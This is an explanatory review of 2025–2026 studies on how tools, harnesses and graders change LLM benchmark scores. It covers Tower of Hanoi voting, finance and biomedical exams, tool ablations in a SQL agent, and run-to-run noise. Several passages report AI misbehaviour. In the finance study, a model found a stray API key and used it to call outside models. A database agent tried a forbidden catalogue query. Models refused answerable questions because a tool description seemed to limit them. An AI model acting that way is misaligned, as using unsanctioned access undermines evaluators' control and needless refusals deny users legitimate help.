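Other researchers had much more success with one move at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed more than a million moves without a mistake, using relatively small models without a reasoning mode. Their harness made a fresh model call for each step and passed the new position to the next call. It discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, and sampled the rest until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and there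 is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability:

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and a four-vote lead, the chance of error on one move falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100 million. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right in a 20-disk puzzle is then about 99%, compared with practically zero without voting. The models had no tools for solving the puzzle, but the harness handled much of the position tracking and error correction.

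*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) put the solution strategy in every prompt and compared a single long answer, repeated restarts and one move per call. One move per call generally worked best. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step, which is low enough for voting to work. Unlike in Su and colleagues' experiment, the prompts in these experiments contained a strategy, the model did not see its earlier moves, and some versions used voting. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time on this puzzle, so it is unclear which prevents the loops.

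### Whether tools hide the reasoning

Apple's argument against tools is strongest when the tool runs code. Once the model has written the standard program, the computer makes every move, and the final answer is no evidence that the model could have made them itself. The argument is much weaker when the tool moves one disk at a time, because the model still has to choose each move and the transcript shows where it goes wrong. The loops that Su and colleagues found are evidence about step-by-step execution, and by Apple's argument tool use cannot provide such evidence.

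The opposing claim, that a written list mainly tests transcription, also holds only in part. It was prompted by Tower of Hanoi but fits Checker Jumping better. Pushkin and Abbé separated wrong moves from mistakes in writing down the position after a move. On Checker Jumping, most of o4-mini's mistakes were in writing down the position, such as leaving out one counter from a long row of identical ones. On Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most mistakes were wrong moves, even though the prompt explained the strategy.

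A correct written list of moves is good evidence that a model can apply a method many times without losing track. A wrong list is harder to interpret, because the model may have chosen a bad move, lost track of the position or stopped early. Asking for a program tests whether the model knows the method, but not whether it can carry out the moves itself. Stepwise play tests whether the model can choose each move from a known position, although the score also depends on what the harness stores and corrects.

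### Results with newer models

The original scores come from models that are now well over a year old. The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.2, which Pushkin and Abbé tested at a low reasoning setting in a paper from March 2026. It solved Checker Jumping with 17 counters on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs when given the strategy in the prompt and a harness that looked several moves ahead and took votes. In Apple's text-only test, models' accuracy had collapsed on the same puzzle at four counters a side, or 24 moves. The model, the prompt and the harness all changed between the two tests, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

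None of these experiments included the stronger models released later in 2026. They show that early-2025 models collapse at eight disks, but not whether, or at how many disks, current models would fail on puzzles whose solutions fit within the output limit. The output limit still applies to any model, and at ten tokens per move, a written solution for 15 disks takes about 328,000 tokens.

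## The same questions scored with and without tools

A Tower of Hanoi prompt contains everything the solver needs, so a tool can only help the model carry out the moves. On most question sets, a tool can also supply facts that the model lacks. Evaluators usually measure this help by giving a model the same questions with and without tools and comparing the scores. Developers publish both scores for many tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields. Because the questions are the same, their difficulty can't explain a gap between the scores, but the harnesses used for the two runs may differ in much more than the tools.

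### Large gains on Japanese finance exams

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams, which cover accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. Without tools, a model answered each question in a single response. With tools, it had a terminal and web access, and could work on each question for up to six hours. Each score is an average over three runs.

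All 12 models scored higher with tools. The table lists five of them, and its last column shows the gain divided by the points the model missed without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (pp) | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 0.6 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 97.3% | 3.7 | 58% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 92.9% | 9.5 | 57% |
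| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1% | 74.7% | 15.6 | 38% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7% | 87.6% | 29.9 | 71% |

Measuring improvement in points makes tools look less useful to the strongest models, because they have less room to improve. Claude Fable 5, for example, could not have gained more than 4.2 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained over twice as many points as GPT-6 Astra, but tools removed about the same share of each model's errors.

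The models' ranking changed little. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. The main exception was GLM 5.3 Flash, which rose from eleventh place to seventh. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that knowledge stored in a model helps it decide what to look up and how to apply what it finds. That is plausible, but a model that knows more may also be better at reasoning or at using a terminal, and a correlation can't separate these explanations.

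The with-tools scores have an advantage because each is the best result from up to three harnesses. But the gains don't depend on taking the best result, because Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent were each used with all 12 models and both raised every model's score. With Terminus-2 alone, the rank correlation is 0.83. The developers' own harnesses were less reliable. Claude Fable 5 scored 91.9% in Claude Code, 3.9 points below its score without tools, and Kimi K2.6 scored 43.9% in Kimi Code, 15.2 points below. An evaluator who tested only those two combinations would have concluded that tools lower scores.

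Most of the benefit of tools probably came from looking things up, since missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure without them. Four models examined more closely retrieved web pages for 56% to 66% of the questions and ran calculations for 9% to 28%. One accounting question depended on rules that Japan had amended in March 2026. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 relied on the old rules and failed in all three runs. With tools, it downloaded the law in force on the date set by the exam and answered correctly in all three.

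### No clear gain on unsolved biomedical questions

Tools made much less difference in *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), which gave models unanswered biomedical research questions, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. There is no answer key, so a language model grades each answer against a prewritten checklist of five to eight items, such as facts to mention, uncertainties to acknowledge and claims to support with evidence. An answer passes if it earns at least half of the weighted points. The agents had ten tools for searching sources such as PubMed and a clinical trial registry, and could use them for up to ten rounds.

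On a core set of 657 hard questions, GLM-5.1 passed 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without. Jeong also compared the two settings on 656 matched questions by type of checklist item, and the no-tool answers scored at least as high on every type. They scored 19.3% for citing real evidence, against 17.1% with tools, although a search tool should help most there.

However, the way the questions were selected biases the comparison against tools. A question entered the core set only if GLM-5.1 and two other models had all failed it while using tools. GLM-5.1 then got a second attempt with tools at a different sampling setting, but this did not remove the bias. The bias is clearest in the 423 questions that all three models failed again on the second attempt. On these, GLM-5.1 scores 0% with tools by construction and 19.9% without them, so the gap is not evidence that removing the tools improved the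 model's performance.

GLM-5.1 also tended not to use its tools. On one set of 525 questions in the benchmark, it gave 65% of its answers without making a tool call. When an agent does this, the comparison is partly between a model without tools and a model that has tools but doesn't use them.

GPT-5.5 gives a fairer test because it played no part in choosing the questions. It passed 66.7% of the core set with tools and 60.8% without. Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage, but the data are also consistent with a modest one. If tools made no difference and the two runs were independent samples, a gap of at least 5.9 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. On the subset of 423 questions, the gap was 4.0 points, which could easily arise by chance.

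The kind of question may explain much of the contrast with the finance exams. A tax question has an answer in a statute, so finding the statute is most of the task. A search about an unsolved problem can return only background, much of which a large model may already have learned in training.

### Questions that require code

In both of these studies, a model could ignore its tools and answer from memory. Some benchmarks prevent this by requiring the model to run code to get an answer. *Same Biology, Different Scores* examines this case with DISSECT, a biosecurity benchmark of nine tasks that includes two matched pairs, one in molecular biology and one in biosecurity reasoning. Both tasks in a pair test the same scientific content, but only one requires code.

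Some models scored near the maximum without code and near the minimum with it, and the ranking of models could change between versions. Someone who saw only the scores with code could have concluded that these models didn't know the biology. The evidence is preliminary because there were only two pairs, and it doesn't establish how common the problem is in other biology benchmarks.

A matched pair also lets evaluators estimate how many failures come from the code requirement. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly without code and 20 with it. If its answers without code reflect what it knows, it lacked the knowledge for at most 10 of its 80 failures with code. The other 70 or more must have another cause.

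Models can score lower with tools for reasons other than poor coding. In DISSECT, a tool interface made some models refuse questions they were willing to answer without tools. A grader that records only right and wrong answers would count such a refusal as a lack of ability. Code tools could also lower scores on tasks that depended mainly on reasoning.

### Which questions did the tools add?

A model can get the same total score with and without tools while solving different questions. If it solves 60 of 100 questions in each setting, the two sets of solved questions may be identical or have as few as 20 in common. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, GPT-5.5 had the same pass rate in two harnesses but solved different tasks.

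In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the sets of solved questions. They studied two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to crop images or do calculations while they reason. Each agent answered questions about everyday images, text recognition, charts and mathematics, once normally and once with a prompt that forbade code. The comparison also included a third model, trained on a filtered version of DeepEyesV2's training data with all tool calls removed.

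Let *T* be the set of questions an agent solved with tools, *F* the set it solved with code forbidden, and *P* the set solved by the model trained without tools. The share of the agent's successes that were also reachable without tools is:

|*T* ∩ (*F* ∪ *P*)| / |*T*|

Vertical bars give the number of questions in a set, ∩ means "in both sets", and ∪ means "in at least one set". Of the questions DeepEyesV2 answered correctly with tools, 93.2% were also answered correctly in at least one of the two no-tool settings, leaving only 6.8% that were not. For Thyme, the figures were 96.0% and 4.0%.

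A tool call in a transcript is weak evidence that the tool helped. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that had to identify what a glove in a picture was made of. Before answering, it wrote and ran a program that only displayed the original picture again. A model without tools got the right answer on its first try.

The high percentages overstate the case somewhat. The no-tool side had two chances at each question, one of them from a different model. Guo and colleagues also report results for each agent against itself, limited to questions on which it called a tool:

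| | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

When DeepEyesV2 called a tool and answered correctly, it was also right without tools 85% of the time (52.3 out of 61.6), lower than 93.2%. For Thyme, the figure is 94%. But Thyme rarely called a tool. The analysis of tool calls covered 804 of its answers, compared with 28,144 from DeepEyesV2 on the same tests. Thyme therefore probably used no tool in either setting on most of the questions in its 96.0%.

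The counts in the bottom two rows of the table are nearly equal, so the agents' total scores hardly changed. Tools may have corrected some answers and spoiled others. But a model whose answers vary from run to run would produce the same pattern even if tools had no effect, because it would solve some questions only in the first run and others only in the second. Repeating the no-tool setting would show how much the answers vary between runs.

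Forbidding code lowered DeepEyesV2's score from 88.1% to 83.3% on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, but raised it from 72.5% to 73.8% on MathVista, a mathematics test. The score on ChartQA might have dropped because the tools had been helping, or because the instruction not to use code was unfamiliar to a model that had learned to answer with code available.

### Sorting questions with repeated runs

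One way to reduce the effect of chance is to run each question several times. Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, ran every question five times with tools and five times without, then sorted the questions by the number of correct answers. They applied these rules from top to bottom:

| Category | Correct with tools | Correct without tools | With-tools runs that called a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-independent | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | any number |
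| Tool-beneficial | 4 or 5 | 0 to 2 | 3 or more |
| Challenging | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | any number |
| Tool-harmful | 0 to 2 | 4 or 5 | 3 or more |
| Ambiguous | all other cases | all other cases | all other cases |

The last column keeps a question from counting as tool-beneficial when the model hardly used the tool. For example, a question can't count if the model answers it correctly five times with tools available but calls one only twice.

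Zhao and colleagues classified the questions in seven image benchmarks using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that could zoom in on parts of a picture. Tools raised its average score from 57.2% to 63.3%, but at most 12.4% of the questions in any benchmark were tool-beneficial. Results for four of the benchmarks show how the categories relate to the scores:

| Benchmark | Tool-beneficial | Tool-harmful | Score without tools | Score with tools |
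|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomBench | 12.4% | 2.8% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
| MMStar | 1.8% | 2.9% | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 2.7% | 3.2% | 49.6% | 47.4% |
| V*Bench | 0% | 0% | 74.9% | 84.3% |

In the first three rows, the score rises where tool-beneficial questions outnumber tool-harmful ones and falls where they don't. On V*Bench, however, the score rose by more than nine points although none of the questions was tool-beneficial. The thresholds are strict, so a question that improves from three correct answers to five counts as ambiguous. Tools can therefore raise a score by making many uncertain answers slightly more reliable, which the categories don't capture.

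With only five runs in each setting, chance can also affect how a question is labeled. Suppose that tools make no difference to a question and the model gets it right 60% of the time in either setting. The model will get at least four of five right with tools about 34% of the time, and at most two of five right without them about 32% of the time. Both will happen about 11% of the time, so the rule would label about 11% of such questions tool-beneficial, provided the model called its tools often enough. It would label just as many tool-harmful. The difference in size between the two categories is therefore more informative than the size of either one.

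The labels also depend on the model. Without tools, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct got only 12% of the tool-beneficial questions right, as expected, because failing without tools is part of the definition. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct got 36% of them right without tools. The "tool-beneficial" label therefore describes a question only for one model in one harness, and can't be applied to every model a benchmark tests.

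### The harm from a tool nobody needs

Merely offering a tool causes some of the harm. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. The first question in each pair, such as a request for the current weather in Paris, needed the tool. The second was on the same subject but needed only general knowledge, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The tool could not answer it.

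Six models answered 98.2% of the general-knowledge questions correctly without a tool, but only 63.5% with the unneeded tool available. The questions were worded identically in both cases, and the harness included no instruction to use or avoid the tool.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
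| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Needless tool calls can't explain the whole drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 points but called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so the calls could account for at most 7.8 of those points. In many of the other failures, the model declined to answer. For example, Flash-Lite correctly identified an instrument as an anemometer when it had no tool, but when it had the tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently treated the tool's description as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. Llama 3.3 70B called the tool in 76% of trials, so needless calls probably caused more of its errors.

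The drop was especially large when the tool did something similar to what the question asked. In the mathematics pairs, the tool computed definite integrals and the general-knowledge question asked for an indefinite integral. The median model got 37% of these questions right. An earlier successful tool call in the same conversation restored 410 of the 1,056 correct answers that the models had lost, but the models then missed 232 other questions that they had answered correctly when the tool was available without an earlier call.

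A one-sentence instruction about the scope of the tool raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4%. For some models, the instruction also reduced tool use on questions that needed the tool. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, and two showed almost no effect, so newer models may not have the problem. The experiment still shows that a lower score with tools can come from the tool's description alone. If a benchmark offers the same large set of tools for every question, models could lose points in this way on questions that need none of them.

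### Penalised for tools that were not there

The grader can also create a difference between the settings. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) examines a scoring instrument in which a language model rates another model's answers from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions. One of these, Tool Execution, covers the choice and use of tools. Models that used no tools received low marks on this dimension, even when the experimenters had provided no tools.

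Doleh and colleagues rewrote the scoring rules to depend on which tools the model actually had. The average Tool Execution score rose from 3.020 in a batch of 300 answers to 4.775 in a later batch of 2,195. Because the overall score is the average of the nine dimensions, a change of this size in one dimension moves it by about 0.2 points, slightly more than the difference between simple and moderately difficult tasks in one test of the instrument. An error in one scoring rule could therefore have looked like an effect of tools on the model's general performance.

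The corrected marks also have a drawback. Nearly all of them are close to 5, so they do little to distinguish one no-tools answer from another. Leaving the dimension out of the no-tools score would avoid both problems, if the evaluator also leaves it out of the with-tools score when comparing the two.

### Whether the package helps, and why

Running the same questions with and without tools can show whether a package of tools, prompts and budget helps a particular model. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy the package. On the finance exams, GLM 5.3 Flash clearly benefited, gaining 29.9 points in Terminus-2 and 19.3 in mini-SWE-agent.

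The scores don't show which part of the package was responsible. Web search is the obvious candidate, but the agent setup may also have helped in other ways. Without tools, GLM 5.3 Flash sometimes reasoned until it reached the output limit of 131,072 tokens and never gave an answer, as did four other models. As an agent, it worked over several turns and wrote its answer to a file, which could have prevented some of these failures even if it had looked nothing up.

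The package can also contain things the experimenters didn't intend to include. In early trials, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally left a key for a paid model service in the agents' working environment and omitted an image that one tax question needed. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the key and made 59 calls to outside services, including 33 that prompted another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to solve the problem. A correct answer from that run would have been partly the work of other models. The final results exclude these trials. In the final Terminus-2 runs, published answers appeared in search results in 8 of 11,556 attempts, which the researchers scored as zero.

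Reading transcripts can uncover such cases but can't establish what the model would have done without a particular search or an extra turn. Finding that out requires testing the model under conditions between the two settings, such as a harness with the same number of turns and the same budget but no web access.

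## Experiments that separate what a tool does from what it shows

Many tools both act on an environment and show the agent part of it. A text editor, for example, changes a file and displays its contents. Researchers often measure a tool's value with a tool ablation, in which they remove the tool and treat the change in success as its contribution. Removing the editor takes away both the ability to edit the file and the view of it, so a designer can't tell from the result whether a read-only viewer would have done just as well. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested conditions between the full agent and the agent without the tool.

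### A database agent and its translator

*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that answers business questions by writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Company databases can have hundreds of tables with cryptic names, so the agent works through a semantic layer, a dictionary of the data in business terms. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) describes the agent's design. In one example, the term "orderedRevenue" stands for the column ORDERED_REVENUE.

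The agent has three tools. The first lists the business terms but not the real names of tables and columns. The second, a translator, takes a structured request in business terms, compiles it into SQL and returns the SQL with a few rows of results. The third runs the agent's final query and ends the task. The prompt forbids the agent from querying the database's catalogue, so the translator's SQL is its only direct source of real names. Because the translator can't express every query, the agent typically calls it several times, reads the names in the SQL and then writes the final query itself.

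An agent without the translator loses both a compiler and its view of the names. To tell these losses apart, Khoeurn and colleagues built a read-only substitute. It is a lookup tool that takes business terms and returns the table and column behind each one, without composing or running a query. Writing *p* for the success rate, the ablation effect then splits in two:

*p*(full system) − *p*(ablation) = [*p*(full system) − *p*(substitute)] + [*p*(substitute) − *p*(ablation)]

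The equation only subtracts *p*(substitute) and adds it back, so it holds for any third condition, even an irrelevant one. The brackets are informative when the substitute shows the agent the same information as the translator. The left bracket then compares two agents with equal information, one with the translator and one without. The right bracket compares two agents without the translator, only one of which can look up the names.

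Statisticians call a quantity like the left bracket a controlled direct effect. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines it as the difference in average outcome when an experimenter switches a cause on and off while holding a second variable fixed at a chosen level. Here the cause is the translator, the outcome is success, and the fixed variable is what the agent can see.

The right bracket measures the value of seeing the names for an agent without the translator. The experiment had no condition in which the translator worked but the names stayed hidden, so seeing them might be worth more or less to an agent that has the translator.

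### Checking that the information matches

The tasks came from Spider 2.0-Lite, a benchmark of questions about realistic databases. Of these tasks, 135 used SQLite, a small database program, and 197 used BigQuery, Google's cloud database service. The agent succeeded if its final query returned the same results as the reference solution. Each condition ran three times.

Khoeurn and colleagues measured whether the substitute matched the translator. A program searched everything the agent had read before its final query, including the prompt and the tool responses, for the names of real columns. It counted the visible columns and calculated what share of the columns in the reference solution were among them. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on BigQuery:

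| Condition | Columns visible | Needed columns visible | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13.6 | 92% | 64.8% |
| Full system plus a catalogue tool | 17.5 | 97% | 75.8% |
| No translator, all columns in the prompt | 29.6 | 100% | 76.6% |
| No translator, lookup of whole tables | 20.0 | 99% | 78.2% |
| No translator, lookup of single terms | 13.7 | 95% | 83.1% |
| No translator and no replacement (ablation) | 12.2 | 75% | 58.2% |

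The single-term lookup is the matched substitute for the translator. The two richer replacements show much more than the translator does, so comparing with either would mix the effect of losing the translator with the effect of gaining information. The ablated agent still "sees" 12.2 columns because many business terms match column names.

The match holds on average but not in every run. In 35 of 411 paired runs, the agent with the translator saw fewer of the needed columns than the agent with the lookup, often because a translator call failed. Without those runs, the lookup's lead on tasks with an official SQL solution shrinks from 16.1 to 13.3 percentage points, so most of the lead remains when the translator delivered the names. The measure also counts only whether a name appeared in the text, not whether the model understood what the name referred to.

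### Two effects that nearly cancel

On BigQuery, removing the translator lowered Gemini's success rate from 64.8% to 58.2%. If the translator made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the drop of 6.6 pp is not statistically significant. A developer who ran only the ablation might decide that the translator hardly matters. With the lookup, however, the agent succeeded on 83.1% of tasks:

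- full system minus substitute: 64.8 − 83.1 = −18.3 pp
- substitute minus ablation: 83.1 − 58.2 = +24.9 pp

Both effects are significant, and they add up to the ablation's +6.6 pp. Access to the real names helped the agent a lot, but the agent did much worse when it had to get them through the translator.

In an average run, the agent with the translator failed 41.7 tasks that the agent with the lookup solved, and solved only 5.7 that the other failed. In 25.7 of the 41.7 failures, the translator had worked at least once and the agent had then written a wrong query by hand. In another 11.0, the agent had asked for a business metric that the translator couldn't compile. The agent's final query built on the translator's SQL in only about 10 of 197 tasks.

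In one task, the agent needed three tables to find which port in a certain region, inside a US state, lay most often within the wind radius of named Atlantic storms. Its first translator call revealed the table of hurricanes. The translator rejected the second call, which asked for states without a metric, and silently dropped the states from the third because it had no path for joining the tables. The agent then tried the forbidden catalogue with the tool that runs the final query, which ended the task. When given the lookup instead, the agent asked for seven terms at once, received their tables and columns, and wrote the query itself. It solved the task in all three runs with the lookup and in none of the three with the translator.

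This failure came from the translator's limits, so the −18.3 pp applies to this translator and not to query compilers in general. The two agents also had different instructions and response formats, and on SQLite the one with the translator read 40,900 prompt tokens per task, against 24,700 for the one with the lookup. Khoeurn and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions by cutting the detailed guidance and worked examples from both prompts. On SQLite, success with the translator fell from 80.0% to 76.0% while success with the lookup stayed at 88.4%, so the original instructions had been helping the agent that used the translator.

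Other parts of the setup could still affect the results. Khoeurn and colleagues ran Gemini with extended thinking turned off, although Kim and colleagues had found that this substantially lowered the same agent's accuracy with an earlier Gemini model. More reasoning might help the agent work around the translator's limits. With Qwen3.5-27B, another of the models, the translator appeared to beat the lookup until the researchers repaired a parser that was rejecting long handwritten queries.

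### Databases with meaningless names

An agent without the translator can often guess that "orderedRevenue" is stored in a column called ORDERED_REVENUE. It may also remember the names from its training data, since the benchmark's databases are public. To remove both shortcuts, Khoeurn and colleagues ran a renamed-schema control, in which they copied the 30 SQLite databases and replaced every table and column name with a code such as t_8e107 or c_06e4c. They kept the data and the business terms the same.

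Gemini's success rate without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. It barely changed with the lookup (88.4% to 87.4%) or with the full system (80.0% to 79.0%). The measured effect of removing the translator therefore grew from 3.2 to 56.8 percentage points, although the translator worked no better than before and still trailed the lookup by 8.4 points.

The table gives the split for all three models in percentage points. Because of rounding, the last two columns don't always add up exactly to the first.

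| Model and database | Ablation effect | Full system minus substitute | Substitute minus ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite renamed | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | +7.9 | −4.7 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite renamed | +32.6 | −13.3 | +45.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |
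| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite | −1.2 | −5.2 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite renamed | +4.2 | −7.4 | +11.6 |

The ablation effect ranges from slightly negative to very large, mostly because the agents differ in how well they can find or guess the names by other means. Qwen3.5-27B couldn't guess them on BigQuery even without the renaming, and it solved only 9.6% of tasks there without the translator. The full system did worse than the lookup in all eight settings, significantly in six.

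Gemini was even worse at guessing than the 22.2% suggests, because some descriptions in the semantic layer contained sample SQL, which the researchers had updated with the new names. On 24 tasks where no renamed name appeared in the descriptions, every model failed all 72 runs without the translator.

The ablation result is still the right one to use for a developer who plans to delete the translator without replacing it, which would severely hurt performance on the renamed databases. But that isn't a good reason to keep the translator when a simple lookup works better. The best lookup also depended on the model. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, did better on SQLite when it could look up whole tables (26.9%) than single terms (20.7%), possibly because it was worse at asking for the columns it needed.

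All of this evidence comes from one agent and one family of benchmarks. Researchers can apply the method to other tools, such as web-page readers or file viewers, but the study provides no evidence that those tools would also be harmful.

### How much identical runs differ

A difference between conditions means little unless it is larger than the noise floor, the amount by which results change when the same setup is run again. Khoeurn and colleagues measured this by repeating runs of the full system with Gemini. On SQLite, the success rates of the three runs differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, but 19% to 20% of tasks changed outcome between any two runs. On BigQuery, the rates differed by 1.0 to 6.1 percentage points, and 18% to 22% of tasks changed outcome.

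The total can stay steady because changes in opposite directions cancel. If a share *f* of *n* tasks changes outcome, and each change is independent and equally likely to go either way, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of:

√(*f* / *n*)

If a fifth of 197 tasks change, this is about 3.2 percentage points, so two single runs of the same agent would quite often differ by 5 points. Averaging three runs per condition lowers it to about 1.8 points, which is small compared with an effect of 18 or 25 points but not with an ablation effect of 3.

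Other agent benchmarks show similar instability. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs with the same setup, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between them. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 coding tasks changed outcome between two runs at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always pick the most likely next token.

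Temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical in practice, partly because the software that serves a model can group and round calculations differently each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Across ten repetitions of the same setup, the highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and temperature 0 did not reduce the variation. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, after which each agent was responding to a different history.

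Outcomes vary much less for single tool calls than for multi-step agent runs. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeated 150 function-calling questions ten times at temperature 0, and the outcome changed for only 0.7% to 2.7% of them, depending on the model. The tasks and models differ from those in the agent studies, but the contrast is consistent with small differences growing over many steps.

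If a fifth of outcomes change by chance between two runs, an agent will solve about 10% of tasks only in the first run and 10% only in the second. Guo and colleagues found a similar split between the questions their image agent DeepEyesV2 solved only with tools and those it solved only without them. Their questions were shorter than these database tasks and probably less noisy, so chance may not explain the whole pattern.

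### Giving the model the tool's answer

In the database study, the agent had to decide what to look up. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, removed that decision in one condition by printing the tool's answer in the prompt. They tested whether tools make comparisons between models more stable when the wording of a question changes.

They tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on questions about molecules, graphs, written music, financial tables and mathematics. Each question came in five wordings that made the same request. One put the question before the molecule and another put it after, for example, and the closing instructions ranged from "Reply with a single letter" to "Output just the letter of the best candidate". None of the wordings mentioned tools. The main conditions were:

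| Condition | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer at once, without reasoning or tools |
| Reasoning | Write out its reasoning first, without tools |
| Tool loop | Reason and call tools, up to six times |
| Constant tools | The same loop, but every tool answers "no information" |
| Supplied report | Answer at once, with the tool's output already in the prompt |

Comparing constant tools with reasoning measures the effect of the loop, including the tool descriptions and the calling format. Comparing working tools with constant tools measures the effect of the information. The supplied report provides the information without the loop, for the kinds of question that a tool can answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski treat these comparisons as diagnostic contrasts rather than a complete separation of causes, because one change can affect several things at once. For instance,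 a model that keeps getting "no information" may call again or stop at a different point.

One question asked for the number of non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule, which one of the tools could count. Qwen3-8B called the tool under four of the five wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms in prose, ran out of space before calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the prompt included the tool's report, it answered correctly under all five wordings. The tool would have given the same report every time, so the model failed only because it didn't call the tool.

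The study measures stability by how much the score difference between two models varies across wordings. If model A leads model B by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another, the spread is 17 points. On the molecule questions, the median spread across pairs was 17 points with the tool loop and 2 points with the report supplied. In 4 of the 15 pairs with the tool loop, one model led by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed by more than 5 under another. No pair reversed like this when the models reasoned or answered directly without tools.

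The supplied reports brought accuracy on molecules to between 98% and 100%, which left the models little room to differ. The spreads also didn't widen when accuracy was lower, so this ceiling doesn't explain their stability. Replacing 27% of the molecule reports with wrong ones cut accuracy by about a quarter, but no pair's spread was wider than for direct answers without reports. On music, where the supplied reports brought models only to about 60%, the spreads didn't widen either.

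### Accuracy and the decision to call

The model's decision to call explains most of the instability on molecules. Let *c* be the call frequency, the share of questions on which the model calls a tool at least once. Let *a*₁ be its accuracy on those questions and *a*₀ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is the weighted average *c* *a*₁ + (1 − *c*) *a*₀, which rearranges to:

accuracy = *a*₀ + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

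Phi-4 called a tool on half of the molecule questions on average and got 75% of them right. Models that called a tool were right 97% to 100% of the time. If *a*₁ was 0.98 for Phi-4, then *a*₀ was 0.52, because 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.75. This is close to the 51% that Phi-4 scored with tools that gave no information.

Phi-4's call frequency varied by 27 points across the five wordings. If it ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, the equation gives:

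- 0.52 + 0.37 × 0.46 = 0.69
- 0.52 + 0.64 × 0.46 = 0.81

Changing the wording would then shift Phi-4's score by 12 points, even if its accuracy with and without a tool call stayed the same. Qwen3-30B-A3B made tool calls about equally often under every wording and scored close to 100%, so its lead over Phi-4 would range from about 19 to 31 points depending on the wording.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that call frequency accounts for 94% of the variation in the differences between models on molecules, 75% on graphs and 57% on music, but less than 10% on tables and mathematics. On tables and mathematics, the tools return only intermediate values, so the outcome also depends on which tool the model chooses and how it uses the result.

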